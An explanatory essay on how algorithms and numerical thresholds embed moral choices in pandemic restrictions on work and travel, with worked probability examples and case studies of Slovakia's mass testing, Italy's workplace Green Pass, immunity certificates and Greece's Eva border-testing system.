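# AI and the moral decision in pandemic restrictions on work and travel

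## Pandemic restrictions and the points where an algorithm can enter

During a pandemic, governments limit where people may go and whether they may work, so that fewer people catch the infection and hospitals can cope with those who do. Quarantine is centuries old, but during COVID-19 health authorities also had phone records, laboratory databases and forecasting models. Some let software estimate who was likely to be infected, choose whom to test, or switch a person's permission to travel on and off. Any such limit protects some people and burdens others, and somebody has to decide how much burden is acceptable. That ethical and political choice can be built into software without anyone intending it.

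Two imaginary people feel well but are told to stay at home. One is a traveller returning from a holiday in a country where infections are rising. An officer scans her passport, a screen turns red, and the officer hands her an order to spend ten days at home. The other is a man who works nights in a warehouse and is paid by the shift. He gets a text message saying that he stood near a colleague who has since tested positive, and that he must stay at home until a test clears him.

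Everyone who contributed to the decision can truthfully point to somebody else. The officer only read a screen, and no official wrote the text message for this particular man. An epidemiologist estimated infection rates abroad, an engineer set how near and how long counts as contact, a minister signed the regulation that specified the ten days, and a legislature gave the minister that power.

### Kinds of restriction, and the vocabulary of testing

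A restriction is a rule or order that limits someone's work, travel or movement to prevent infection. Quarantine separates people who may have caught the infection from others, while isolation separates people known to have it. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly all countries, make almost the same distinction. The World Health Organization's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the amended text, which applies quarantine to "suspect" persons who are not ill. A suspect is anyone whom a state considers exposed or possibly exposed, so even the definition leaves room for judgement. The traveller and the warehouse worker are both in quarantine, and the worker's colleague is in isolation.

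Whole groups are subject to other restrictions, such as entry bans, curfews, workplace closures, and requirements to show a test result or vaccination certificate at a border or factory gate. Piper, Lee and Nonis, who study border measures, conclude in The Conversation (2026) that early and stringent travel measures slowed the arrival and spread of the virus in New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea, but that governments in general coordinated badly and the burden fell unevenly. Governments used travel measures again in the hantavirus and Ebola outbreaks of 2026.

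Restrictions on individuals usually start from a test or a substitute for one, such as a contact record or a risk score. Prevalence is the share of a group that is infected at a given time. Sensitivity is the share of infected people whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of uninfected people whom it clears. A false positive marks an uninfected person as infected, and a false negative misses an infected person.

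In a made-up example, 10,000 travellers arrive, 1% of them are infected, and the test has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Of the 100 infected travellers, the test finds 90 and misses 10. Of the 9,900 uninfected, it wrongly flags 99. If everyone who tests positive is ordered to isolate, the order goes to 189 people, slightly more than half of whom are not infected. If 10% of the travellers were infected, the same test would flag 990 people, only 90 of whom would be uninfected.

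Who is harmed by a test error depends on how the result is used. A false positive on an infection test keeps an uninfected person at home. With an "immunity passport", a document that would let recovered people go back to work, a false positive sends back someone who can still catch and spread the virus. *Ethics & SARS-CoV-2*, a policy brief the WHO Working Group on Ethics & SARS-CoV-2 wrote during the pandemic, named unfair treatment and renewed transmission among the dangers of relying on such tests.

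### Six steps, and four things an algorithm can do at each

A restriction runs from data to appeal in six steps. An authority collects data, estimates risk, applies a threshold or rule to the estimate, issues the order, enforces it, and hears an appeal from anyone who objects. The warehouse worker could go through all of them in two days. His phone records the contact, software estimates his chance of infection from distance and duration, a rule turns the estimate into "stay at home", the message goes out, his work pass stops opening the gate, and he rings a helpline to explain that there was a wall between him and his colleague. (Real cases are messier. An entry ban makes no estimate about the individual at all, because it treats everyone from a country alike.)

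At each step an algorithm can inform a person, recommend something to a person, decide unless a person overrides it, or decide alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea machinery. The most relevant refinement here is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which separates four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out). A single system can automate each function to a different degree, so automation should be assessed separately for each one. The four functions cover the first five steps reasonably well, but appeal has no obvious counterpart, perhaps because the model concerns the person who operates the machine, whereas a quarantine order also affects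 the person quarantined.

The table gives an invented example for each combination.

| Step | Informs | Recommends | Decides unless overridden | Decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Shows border staff recent test results by country | Suggests which travellers to test | Selects travellers; staff can waive a test | Logs contacts from every phone |
| Estimating risk | Gives an epidemiologist one forecast among several | Proposes a risk category for an official to confirm | Sets the category; an official can change it | Passes a score straight to the rule |
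| Applying a threshold or rule | Shows the score beside the legal limit | Proposes quarantine | Marks the case for quarantine; an official can clear it | Treats any score above the limit as quarantine |
| Issuing the order | Assembles the facts for an officer | Drafts an order for signature | Sends the order after an hour unless an officer stops it | Sends the order at once |
| Enforcing it | Reports that a phone has left the house | Suggests whom to visit | Blocks a work pass until an officer restores it | Blocks the pass, with no way for staff to restore it |
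| Hearing an appeal | Retrieves the record for a reviewer | Suggests an outcome | Rejects the appeal unless a reviewer takes it up | Rejects the appeal for good |

Informing and recommending are decision support, because a person still decides the case. In the two right-hand columns, the output can take effect without anyone doing so, which makes it an automated decision. A practical way to tell a recommendation from a decision that someone can override is to ask what happens if the official does nothing. The worker keeps his shift if the system only recommended cancelling it, but loses it if the system made an overridable decision.

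The timing of human review also matters. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has a similar four-level scale, and it counts automated credit decisions as "human-on-the-loop" as long as people can override them afterwards. That may be tolerable for a loan, but an override that cancels a ten-day quarantine on day nine does the quarantined person almost no good.

The left-hand columns can also mislead. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites a warning by Wagner and colleagues that people often "rubber stamp" what an algorithm has prepared because they lack time, context or skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which grades AI systems by the role left to the user, lists meaningless approvals as an open design problem at the level where the user only approves. If an officer has four hundred draft orders to sign before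 noon, the software may in practice be deciding, even though it formally only recommends.

### A moral decision made in advance

The moral decision is how heavily restrictions may burden some people in order to protect others. An official makes it case by case, as when she lets a quarantined man attend his mother's funeral. But a legislature or a design team can make it long beforehand, when it sets goals, weights, thresholds and exceptions.

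Germany's "federal emergency brake" of spring 2021 is a clear example of restrictions tied to numerical thresholds. As the Federal Constitutional Court describes it, a package of restrictions took effect in a district once new infections over seven days had exceeded 100 per 100,000 inhabitants on three consecutive days, and lapsed after five consecutive working days below 100. The package included a curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The Court lists exemptions such as medical emergencies, going to work, and solitary exercise until midnight, so at 2 a.m. a night-shift worker could walk to his warehouse but his neighbour could not go for a run. Schools closed only above 165, a threshold the Court took into account when it asked whether the heavy burden on pupils was reasonable. The Court upheld the measures, as DW reported.

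The rule used no artificial intelligence, but once the infection count crossed the threshold, the curfew began without any local official weighing its burden on residents against the town's hospital capacity. The threshold and order steps were automatic. Parliament had done the weighing when it wrote the rule. It set the infection threshold for closing classrooms 65% higher than the one for a curfew, and it made restrictions slower to lift than to impose. People can disagree with those numbers, but they were public and could be challenged in court.

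Software can include the same kind of choice with much less publicity. Cave, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Using AI ethically to tackle covid-19*, explain that an AI system optimises an objective function, a mathematical statement of its goal, and that any harm left out of the function has no effect on the result. Their example is a system for prioritising hospital resources that predicts deaths but leaves out long covid. A quarantine system built to minimise infections would likewise give zero weight to the warehouse worker's wages, which is a moral decision even if nobody involved noticed making it.

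### How far liberty may give way

Public-health ethics usually starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle of 1859, which holds that a person's liberty may be restricted only to prevent harm to others, never just to protect that person. A climber may therefore risk his own life, but infection is a harder case because people are victims and vectors at once, as Savulescu (2023) observes in *Ethics of Selective Restriction of Liberty in a Pandemic*. A warehouse worker exposed during his shift may expose whoever sits beside him on the bus home. Nobody knows whether he is infected, so he poses only a risk of harm, and many people in quarantine would have infected no one. His absence from work also barely alters the epidemic by itself, and helps only because thousands of others stay at home as well.

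People who fall seriously ill also harm others indirectly, by filling hospital beds that others need. Savulescu argues that in a pandemic this can justify restricting those most likely to fall ill, even if they are no likelier than anyone else to infect others. He acknowledges that smokers and skiers fill beds too, but replies that citizens fund a health system partly so that they can live with ordinary risks, and that a pandemic is an emergency for which the system was never equipped. That seems right for a severe enough pandemic, but it makes the case for coercion depend on a forecast of hospital demand. Counting indirect harm also means treating most private risks as partly risks to others.

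Even where the harm principle applies, it doesn't specify how much risk to others justifies a restriction. Societies let people drive although driving kills bystanders, so the standard can't be zero risk. One popular answer is to take the least restrictive measure that achieves the public-health goal. WHO's *Guidance for Managing Ethical Issues in Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2016) recommends the fewest constraints reasonably possible, which means preferring voluntary cooperation to compulsion and home quarantine to quarantine in an institution. Savulescu objects that this presupposes the goal. If the aim is simply to prevent deaths, the least restrictive measure that achieves it may be close to house arrest for everyone, since seeing no friends saves more lives than seeing a few.

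WHO's documents set different tests for restrictions. In its COVID-19 brief, the WHO working group allowed that, in a global pandemic, governments might focus on the most effective alternative instead of the least restrictive one. For travellers, Article 43 of the Regulations keeps the older test, under which additional measures must not be more restrictive or intrusive than reasonably available alternatives that achieve the "appropriate level of health protection". How much protection is appropriate remains a matter of judgement. States do face some scrutiny, since any state that significantly interferes with international traffic must notify WHO within 48 hours and give its health rationale, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026).

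Proportionality tests are meant to cover what the least-restrictive rule omits. Savulescu cites five conditions from Childress and colleagues: effectiveness, proportionality, necessity, least infringement and public justification. He also sets out the test that UK courts developed for limiting fundamental rights. The objective must be important enough to justify the limit, the measure must be rationally connected to it, the means must go no further than necessary, and the result must strike a fair balance between the individual and the community. In San Francisco in 1900, after a suspected plague death, the authorities blockaded Chinese residents inside Chinatown while white residents left. The blockade fails the requirements of rational connection and necessity, because ethnicity had no bearing on the spread of plague.

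Data helps much more with some parts of such a test than with others. A good model can show whether quarantining contacts reduces infections, and whether five days would work nearly as well as ten. But somebody has to decide how much the reduction and the worker's lost pay each matter before a model can weigh one against the other.

### Who bears the cost, and what they are owed

Savulescu treats the whole matter as one of distributive justice. Plain utilitarianism can require a great deal of people. In his example, a person should accept a 10% chance of dying to remove someone else's 15% chance. He therefore limits what the state may impose with a principle he calls collective easy rescue, which holds that a group ought to act when acting together brings others a large benefit and the burden on each member is small.

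For COVID-19, this leads him towards restricting older people and leaving the young freer, because older people gain more from their own confinement. He cites a 2020 model in which restricting only the over-50s saved more than 400,000 lives in the UK compared with doing nothing, though a general lockdown saved more. His argument depends heavily on such shielding being workable, which is an open question because, as he grants, households mix and carers have families. He also takes seriously the worry that singling out a group stigmatises it, especially where past injustice made the group vulnerable.

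Under WHO's 2016 guidance, people who pose a comparable public health risk should face the same restrictions, and no one should face more or fewer for reasons unrelated to the risk they pose to others. Whether Savulescu's proposal meets this standard depends on whether filling a hospital bed counts as a risk to others. Anyone who includes age in a risk score takes a position on that question, even if unknowingly.

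The same rule can also burden some people more than others. Ten days at home may be easy for the traveller if she has a laptop and a salary, but may leave the warehouse worker unable to pay his rent. Under the 2016 guidance, governments should therefore ensure that people under restriction have food, medical care and contact with family, help households that lose income, and offer a way to challenge the order, after the fact if an emergency leaves no time before. The working group reasoned that people who give up their freedom for others are doing society a service and that society owes them for it. Binding law offers less consistent protection. Article 40 of the Regulations forbids states to charge most travellers for quarantine, but it applies only to travellers, so whether the warehouse worker is compensated for lost wages depends on his own country's law.

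## Turning a test result into a restriction

Suppose a warehouse automatically blocks a worker's pass whenever he tests positive. That rule involves a moral judgment as well as a test result. A positive result only makes infection more probable, and whether it is probable enough to keep him from his job depends on how bad it would be to exclude a healthy worker and how bad it would be to admit an infected one.

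### What a positive result means

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines a test's error rates with the prevalence in the group that takes it. People test positive for two reasons. Some are infected and the test detects it, and their share of the group is prevalence × sensitivity. Others are uninfected and the test errs, and their share is (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity). So the probability P that someone with a positive result is infected is:

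P = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)]

The table applies this to 100,000 people who take an imaginary test with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, at two levels of prevalence.

| | Prevalence 0.2% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people | 200 | 2,000 |
| True positives | 160 | 1,600 |
| False negatives | 40 | 400 |
| False positives | 499 | 490 |
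| Infected share of those testing positive | 24% | 77% |
| Infected share of those testing negative | 0.04% | 0.4% |

As with the 10,000 travellers, a positive result is much more likely to be correct when infection is common. It could mean a 24% chance of infection in September and 77% in November. A negative result cuts the risk to about a fifth of what it was, but the remaining risk is low mainly because few people were infected to begin with.

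### Deriving the threshold

Let R be the burden of restricting an uninfected person. Let H be the net harm averted by restricting an infected one, meaning the illness prevented in other people minus what the restriction costs the infected person. If someone's probability of infection is P, restricting him does expected good of P × H and expected damage of (1 − P) × R. The good exceeds the damage when P × H > (1 − P) × R, which rearranges to:

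P > R ÷ (R + H)

An official who thinks H is nine times R should restrict anyone whose risk exceeds 10%, while a second official who thinks H is twice R should restrict only people whose risk exceeds 33%. At 0.2% prevalence, the first sends the worker with the positive test home and the second lets him work. Data can help estimate H by showing how many people an infected worker is likely to infect. But the officials may agree on that, and on every number in the table, and still disagree about the moral decision, which is how much a lost week of wages matters compared with a coworker's illness.

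The formula can also be used in reverse to find the trade-off a rule implies. "Stay at home if positive" makes sense at 0.2% prevalence only if H is more than about 3.1 times R, but at 2% prevalence the threshold falls to 0.31 times R. If software applies the rule unchanged throughout an epidemic, the implied trade-off shifts by a factor of ten between these two prevalence levels.

This very simple model adds up burdens regardless of who bears them. It also treats each person separately, although infections spread through a population (models of whole populations need their own weights). When R differs between people, so does the level of risk at which they are confined. The warehouse worker loses pay by staying at home and the traveller with a laptop doesn't, so the formula lets the worker go out at a level of risk that would confine the traveller. Few governments would want to defend that,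 and reducing the worker's loss is probably a better response.

### Can scientists leave the threshold to others?

Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, traces the term to Carl Hempel. The version philosophers usually discuss comes from Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so to accept one is to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

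Jeffrey (1956) replied that if accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, then accepting and rejecting hypotheses can't be the scientist's job. On this view, a laboratory should report a probability, such as 24%, and leave the threshold to somebody else. This is practical because the same result can inform decisions with very different stakes, and a cut-off that suits a warehouse shift may be reckless on a cancer ward.

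The division of labour is hard to maintain strictly, though. A rapid test shows a line or no line, so its designers have already chosen a cut-off. Calculating a probability involves further choices. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, uses studies of dioxins to argue that researchers should also consider the consequences of error in the internal stages of their work, wherever an error could do harm outside science.

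Researchers disagreed about the specificity of the rapid antigen tests, which detect viral proteins, that Slovakia gave to most of its population in autumn 2020. Pavelka, Van-Zandvoort and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of population-wide rapid antigen testing on SARS-CoV-2 prevalence in Slovakia*, estimated with 95% certainty that specificity exceeded 99.85%, and concluded that false positives were no major concern. Hledík, Polechová and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test*, used a corrected figure for one Bratislava district and could guarantee a specificity of only 99.6%, on the worst-case assumption that every positive might be false.

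The gap matters because only about 1% of people tested positive in the first national round. A false-positive rate of 0.15% would account for some 15% of those positives, and a rate of 0.4% for nearly 40%. Hledík and colleagues expected the true specificity to be better than their bound. Still, anyone who reports a single probability has to choose between a best estimate and a cautious one, and that choice depends on which mistake seems worse. Scientists can reduce the problem by publishing the range and the assumptions, but somebody then has to decide how to act on it. In *Immunity certification for COVID-19*, Voo, Reis and colleagues (2020) would have governments decide how much error is tolerable, because they are accountable to citizens, rather than private companies, whose interests may differ from the public's.

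### Slovakia, autumn 2020

The Slovak campaign made permission to work depend on a test result for most of the country's 5.45 million people. It covered residents aged 10 to 65 and older people who worked. After a pilot in the four worst-affected districts, the first national round took place on 31 October and 1 November, and a second round followed a week later in 45 of the 79 districts. Across the pilot and both rounds, 5,276,832 tests were used and 50,466 were positive.

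*The impact of repeated mass antigen testing for COVID-19* (Kahanec, Lafférs and Schmidpeter, 2021) reports that anyone who tested positive had to quarantine for ten days, together with household members and recent contacts. Employees had to show their employer a negative certificate before they could work on site. Testing was voluntary, but people who declined it also had to quarantine for ten days. Anyone caught by inspectors in public without a certificate risked a fine of up to €1,659, about one and a half times the average monthly wage. Between 84% and 87% of those eligible took part.

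Quarantining untested people is hard to justify by their own risk of infection. If that risk was around 1%, roughly the share who tested positive nationally, the formula would support quarantine only if H were more than 99 times R. A more plausible reason for the rule is that the prospect of ten days at home persuaded people to get tested. That may be a good reason, but it treats the burden on those who refuse as a means of changing everyone's behaviour.

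The government also used a threshold to choose districts for the second round. On 2 November, the day after the first round ended, it set the threshold at 0.7% of tests positive, although a council of experts had proposed 1.5%. According to the district results that Pavelka and colleagues list, only 19 of the 45 retested districts had reached 1.5%. Zvolen had to retest with 0.70% positive, while Nitra did not with 0.68%.

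Pavelka and colleagues found that the share of people testing positive in the 45 districts fell by 58% within a week. After adjusting for attendance and other differences, they estimated that each round cut prevalence by 56%. They couldn't separate the effect of testing from that of the contact restrictions in force at the same time. The fall is also hard to interpret because, as Kahanec and colleagues point out, people who had tested positive in the first round were in quarantine during the second, along with their close contacts, so the second round sampled a healthier group.

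Kahanec and colleagues used the last-minute threshold as a natural experiment. They left out the pilot districts, compared 41 retested districts with 27 that had only one round, and measured infections by routine testing instead of the campaign's own results. The second round reduced infections by up to about 30%. The effect peaked around 15 days later and had disappeared after three weeks. This is the more convincing of the two estimates, though it covers only the extra round and assumes that infections in the two sets of districts would otherwise have followed similar paths. Mass testing probably slowed the epidemic, but it would have had to be repeated regularly to keep doing so. *Perception of COVID-19 Testing in the Entire Population* cites internal estimates that mass testing had cost more than €400 million by April 2021, when finding one positive case cost about €3,000.

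Much of the benefit seems to have come from restricting people who had not tested positive themselves. When Pavelka and colleagues simulated one pilot district, prevalence fell by 70% between the first two rounds if whole households quarantined, and by only 22% if they did not.

### Italy's workplace Green Pass

Italy tied work to a certificate for much longer. Its Green Pass showed that the holder had been vaccinated, had recovered from COVID-19 or had recently tested negative. The government first required it for travel between regions and for large events, then for indoor restaurants, and from 15 October 2021 for all public and private workplaces. *Testo coordinato del decreto-legge 21 settembre 2021, n. 127* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2021) makes employers responsible for checking passes. Workers without a pass were counted as absent without justification. They lost their pay but kept their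 jobs and faced no disciplinary action. Those who went in anyway risked a fine of €600 to €1,500.

The exceptions also involved moral choices. People with a medical exemption from vaccination needed no pass. Judges needed one to enter their court offices, but lawyers, witnesses and the parties to a case did not, presumably because excluding them would have interfered with justice. In November parliament allowed workers whose pass expired during a shift to finish it. A night worker whose test ran out at 2 a.m. could stay, although his risk of infection was the same as that of someone turned away at the gate with an equally old test.

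The rule was meant to keep infectious people out of workplaces and to persuade the unvaccinated to get vaccinated. *Climbing the 'ladder of intrusiveness'* (Profeti and Toth, 2023) describes how people could avoid vaccination by taking a test every 48 hours, which the government intended to be time-consuming and expensive. After the announcement in September, weekly first doses rose by 51.9% among people in their fifties and by about 44% among those in their forties. The increase soon faded, while the number of rapid tests grew enormously. Many of the most reluctant people evidently preferred to keep testing.

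Studies of the effect on vaccination disagree, partly because they measured different things. In *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe*, Kuznetsova, Diago-Navarro and colleagues (2022) analysed 181 days of Italian data and found no significant change in daily doses when the workplace rule took effect. But they counted all doses, including boosters, and some people had already responded to the rule's announcement before it took effect. By contrast, Oliu-Barton and colleagues, cited in the review *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission*, estimated that the pass raised vaccination in Italy by 10.7 percentage points and prevented 1,331 deaths. Their estimates cover the pass as a whole rather than the workplace rule alone, and they caution that their analysis can't directly establish cause.

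In January 2022 the government removed the testing option for workers over 50, who now needed proof of vaccination or recovery. An unvaccinated 55-year-old could no longer go to work even if he had tested negative that morning. The risk he posed to colleagues that day does not easily explain this. Profeti and Toth report that new variants had already made the government less hopeful that vaccination would stop transmission, and that it had turned to protecting individuals and relieving hospitals. In the formula, H now consisted largely of pressure on hospital beds, the indirect harm in Savulescu's argument. Profeti and Toth read the age limit as partly a compromise within a coalition in which one party, the League, strongly opposed a universal obligation.

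### Immunity certificates

The Green Pass resembled the immunity passport or certificate, which was proposed before vaccines existed and relied on tests for antibodies from a past infection. Brown, Savulescu and colleagues (2020), in *Passport to freedom?*, tentatively supported the idea. They reasoned that lockdowns restrict everyone because nobody knows who is infectious, so there is much less reason to restrict people who are unlikely to catch or spread the virus. These people could also staff hospitals, visit those living alone and pay taxes that support others. Gyngell and Savulescu (2021), in *Ethics of genomic passports*, went further, arguing that confining someone who poses no risk may breach a fundamental right. Critics say that any document limiting freedom on biological grounds threatens human rights. Gyngell and Savulescu replied that the certificate restores the freedom that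 the lockdown limits.

The most immediate objection was that the tests weren't accurate enough. Brown and colleagues considered giving the whole UK population Cellex, an early antibody test with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 96%. If about 4% of the population were immune, some 2.6 million people would wrongly test as immune, half of all those with a positive result. In London, where about 18% had antibodies, a Roche test with 99.8% specificity would wrongly identify only 14,760 of nine million people as immune.

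Brown and colleagues argue that a poor test isn't necessarily worse than none, and the threshold formula helps to show why. R is the burden of keeping an immune person restricted, and K is the expected harm from releasing someone who isn't immune. Releasing a certificate holder is worthwhile if the probability that he is immune exceeds K ÷ (K + R). If few people are infectious, someone without immunity will probably neither catch nor pass on the virus, so K is small and even a certificate that is wrong half the time could justify release. Brown and colleagues add that governments were already easing lockdown for everyone, and that releasing only those who test as immune would spread the virus much more slowly. The comparison is fair but not decisive, because K rises with the number of infections.

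It was also unclear in 2020 how long immunity lasted. Voo and colleagues say any scheme should require reliable markers of protection and a known minimum duration of immunity. If reducing one kind of test error increases the other, they would rather miss some people who are immune than identify people as immune who are not.

Their objections about fairness would remain even with a perfect test. Lacking antibodies doesn't make anyone infectious, so an employer shouldn't treat an applicant without a certificate as a danger. Voting, health care and education should never depend on a certificate, nor should entry to places where masks and distancing already make the risk acceptable. They also worry about burdens on immune people, such as a hospital giving certified staff most of the front-line work. Brown and colleagues answer the general charge of unfairness with an example. If Chris has to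 miss a concert to look after his daughter, fairness doesn't require Patrick to miss it too. The example answers the complaint that some people would enjoy freedoms others lack, but it is less effective against the worry that people who already face discrimination would have more trouble getting tested or would suffer more for lacking a certificate.

Incentives are a more serious problem for certificates based on infection. If only people who have had the disease may work, someone who badly needs wages has a reason to catch it, and he may infect others on the way. The warehouse worker would be more tempted than the traveller. Voo and colleagues think public warnings would deter some people, but that the best deterrent may be to keep most of the benefits open to those without certificates. That is sensible, though it also removes much of the point of having one. Vaccination offered a safer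 route to a certificate and so weakened the incentive. It didn't remove it entirely in Italy, where recovery from infection still earned a pass. (Digital certificates also raise questions of data protection, which depend on what a checker can see and keep.)

### Changing the numbers in the formula

A government can often change the test or the restriction, which people arguing about thresholds tend to take as given. Some of these changes make the moral disagreement matter less.

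One option is to retest people who test positive. In the example at 0.2% prevalence, 659 people tested positive and 160 of them were infected. If all 659 take a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's, 128 infected people and two or three uninfected people will test positive again. Someone who tests positive twice has a 98% probability of being infected, so both officials would restrict them. But the other 32 infected people will test negative the second time. They make up about 6% of those who do, which is below both officials' thresholds but above the 5% threshold of someone who thinks H is 19 times R.

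In practice, errors may not be independent, since whatever caused an error in the first test can cause one in a second test of the same kind, so it helps to use a different and more specific test. Kahanec and colleagues cite a model by Atkeson and colleagues in which a cheap test followed by a more specific one may give the best value for money. Slovakia did not systematically confirm its positives by PCR, the slower laboratory method, and the case study *On Pilot Massive COVID-19 Testing by Antigen Tests in Europe* treats such confirmation as impossible during mass testing. Confirmation may also lead people to stop obeying quarantine orders once they learn how many first results were wrong, according to researchers whom Kahanec and colleagues cite.

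Repeated screening helps catch infections that a single test misses. In *An adaptive, asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 workforce screening program*, 7,497 hospital employees took a test at least once a week, and over 14 months, screening people without symptoms found 414 of the 820 infections. But false positives also accumulate. With 99.5% specificity and independent errors, a worker who tests weekly for 14 months without ever catching the virus has about a 26% chance of at least one false positive. Focusing tests on groups with higher prevalence can make each positive result more likely to be correct.

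A shorter quarantine changes both R and H. If five days at home impose half the burden of ten but avert nine-tenths of the harm, because people are most infectious early on, the threshold for the official who thinks H is twice R falls from 33% to 22%. He would now restrict the worker whose risk is 24%. The second five days add half of R for an uninfected person and avert only a tenth of H, so on his weights they are justified only if the probability of infection is at least 71%. A rule that sends people home for five days after one positive test, and for longer only after a second, would fit these numbers better than a uniform ten days.

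Sick pay lowers R most for people like the warehouse worker. If lost wages make up half his burden and the state replaces them, the same official's threshold drops from 33% to 20%. Taxpayers then bear the cost, but a week's wages spread over all of them hurts less than one household's unpaid rent. H also rises a little, because infected workers keep their income too and have less reason to hide symptoms or avoid a test. Voo and colleagues recommend income replacement for people who must stay at home because they lack immunity. Italy's workplace rule instead withheld wages from workers without a pass. For those who might have chosen vaccination, the lost pay was part of how the rule encouraged them to do so.

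## Choosing which travellers to test: Greece's Eva system

When Greece reopened its borders to tourists on 1 July 2020, it couldn't test everyone who arrived. Hamsa Bastani, who helped design the screening system Greece adopted, told WBUR's *Smarter health* (2022) that 30,000 to 100,000 travellers came each day and that the country could test about 7,500 of them. The country therefore had to choose whom to test, and every traveller selected had to self-isolate until the result came back.

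From 6 August to the end of October, an algorithm called Eva chose which travellers to test at 40 airports, seaports and land crossings. Greece had first planned to pick travellers at random, according to *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues. Eva instead used reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program adjusts its actions based on the outcomes of earlier ones. It selected travellers for testing, then used their laboratory results to adjust later selections.

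### From arrival form to test result

At least 24 hours before arrival, one member of each household filled in a form asking for country and region of origin, age group, gender, date and point of entry, and destination in Greece. Eva then produced the day's list of people to test. Each traveller received a QR code, which an officer scanned to see whether they were on the list.

Medical staff swabbed the selected travellers, and 32 laboratories analysed the samples in pools of five, so one negative result could clear five people. Results took 24 to 48 hours. Infected travellers went into quarantine and contact tracers started work, while everyone else could continue their holiday. Eva also used the results to update its estimates for the following days.

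To estimate risk, Eva sorted travellers into groups, which the designers called types. The form distinguished ten age brackets, three gender options and about 17,000 regions, which makes more than 500,000 possible combinations. Greece was carrying out only about 5,400 tests a day, so most combinations would have had no test results. Eva therefore started with one type per country and split a country's travellers into more types only when the data justified it.

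Each week, Eva used LASSO regression to decide whether to divide a country's travellers into more types. LASSO is a statistical method that predicts an outcome from many variables and sets most of their coefficients to zero. The outcome was each traveller's test result, and the variables were the estimated prevalence in the traveller's country, region, age group and gender. If Madrid kept a positive coefficient, travellers from Madrid were testing positive more often than the figure for Spain would predict, and Eva would split Spain into two types, Madrid and the rest of Spain. Over the whole summer, this procedure picked out only a handful of regions and no age group or gender. Bastani and colleagues suspect that age and gender were never picked out because one form covered a whole household, so a 45-year-old mother's details also stood in for those of her teenage sons.

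Eva then estimated prevalence for each type of traveller from the last two weeks of results. The share of tests that were positive was an unreliable estimate, because only about 2 in 1,000 tests were positive and some countries sent very few travellers. On data for 1 September, the designers found that using this share gave a larger average error than assuming that nobody was infected.

They used a method called empirical Bayes instead, which pulls each type's figure towards the average for similar types:

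estimate = [S ÷ (S + n)] × group average + [n ÷ (S + n)] × share positive

Here n is the number of recent tests on that type, and S is the number of tests that the group average counts as. The method is "empirical" because it calculates both S and the group average from the data, whereas a traditional Bayesian analysis would rely on expert judgement. Each group consisted of countries under the same entry rules. Suppose the group average is 0.2% and S is 300. A country with 1 positive in 50 tests has a raw share of 2%, but its estimate is only 0.46%. A country with 100 positives in 5,000 tests has the same raw share but an estimate of 1.9%. This is a sensible way to handle small samples, though Eva therefore rated travellers from rarely seen countries largely on test results from other countries.

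### Spending tests on information

If Greece gave every test to the types of traveller with the highest estimates, it could miss types that are riskier than estimated. Suppose that 1 of 500 recent tests on travellers from one country was positive, and 40 of 10,000 from another. The second country looks twice as risky, at 0.4% against 0.2%. But a standard 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 1.1% for the first country, and from about 0.3% to 0.5% for the second. The first country may therefore be the riskier one, and Greece will never find out if it tests only travellers from the second. Prevalence can also jump within days, so even a good estimate soon goes out of date.

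Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from imagining a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and has to spend some money on bad machines to discover which are good. Playing the machine that seems best is called exploitation, and trying the others is called exploration.

Eva balanced the two by giving each type a single score, known as an optimistic Gittins index. A type's score is roughly the infection rate that another type, whose rate was known for certain, would need to be equally worth testing. Uncertainty raises the score because the type may turn out to be much riskier than it looks, and if it doesn't, the next day's tests can go to other types. Eva assigned tests one at a time to the type with the highest score, recalculating that score after each one, until it ran out of tests or travellers. It then picked the individuals within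 each type at random.

The delay in results made this harder, because Eva had to allocate thousands of tests each morning before the laboratories had reported on those of the previous two days. A standard bandit algorithm would keep allocating tests to a type whose estimate was still uncertain. The designers instead had Eva treat each test as though it had already returned its expected result. If the estimate for a type was 0.2%, allocating a test added 0.002 of a positive and 0.998 of a negative to its record. This left the estimate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, which lowered the type's score and allowed other types to be tested.

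*Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, a companion paper about the design by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, shows how much this correction mattered on 1 September. Without it, the algorithm would have tested more than half of the arrivals from a country with an estimated 0.54 infections per 1,000 travellers, and only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89. With the correction, the algorithm tested nearly everyone from the riskier country and very few from the safer one.

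The designers also tuned Eva so that every type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests a fortnight. They say this is roughly enough to tell a prevalence of 0.5% from one of 0.1% with high probability. That seems optimistic, because a type with a prevalence of 0.5% would produce one positive or none in about 29% of samples of that size. The minimum therefore gave only limited protection against missing a dangerous type.

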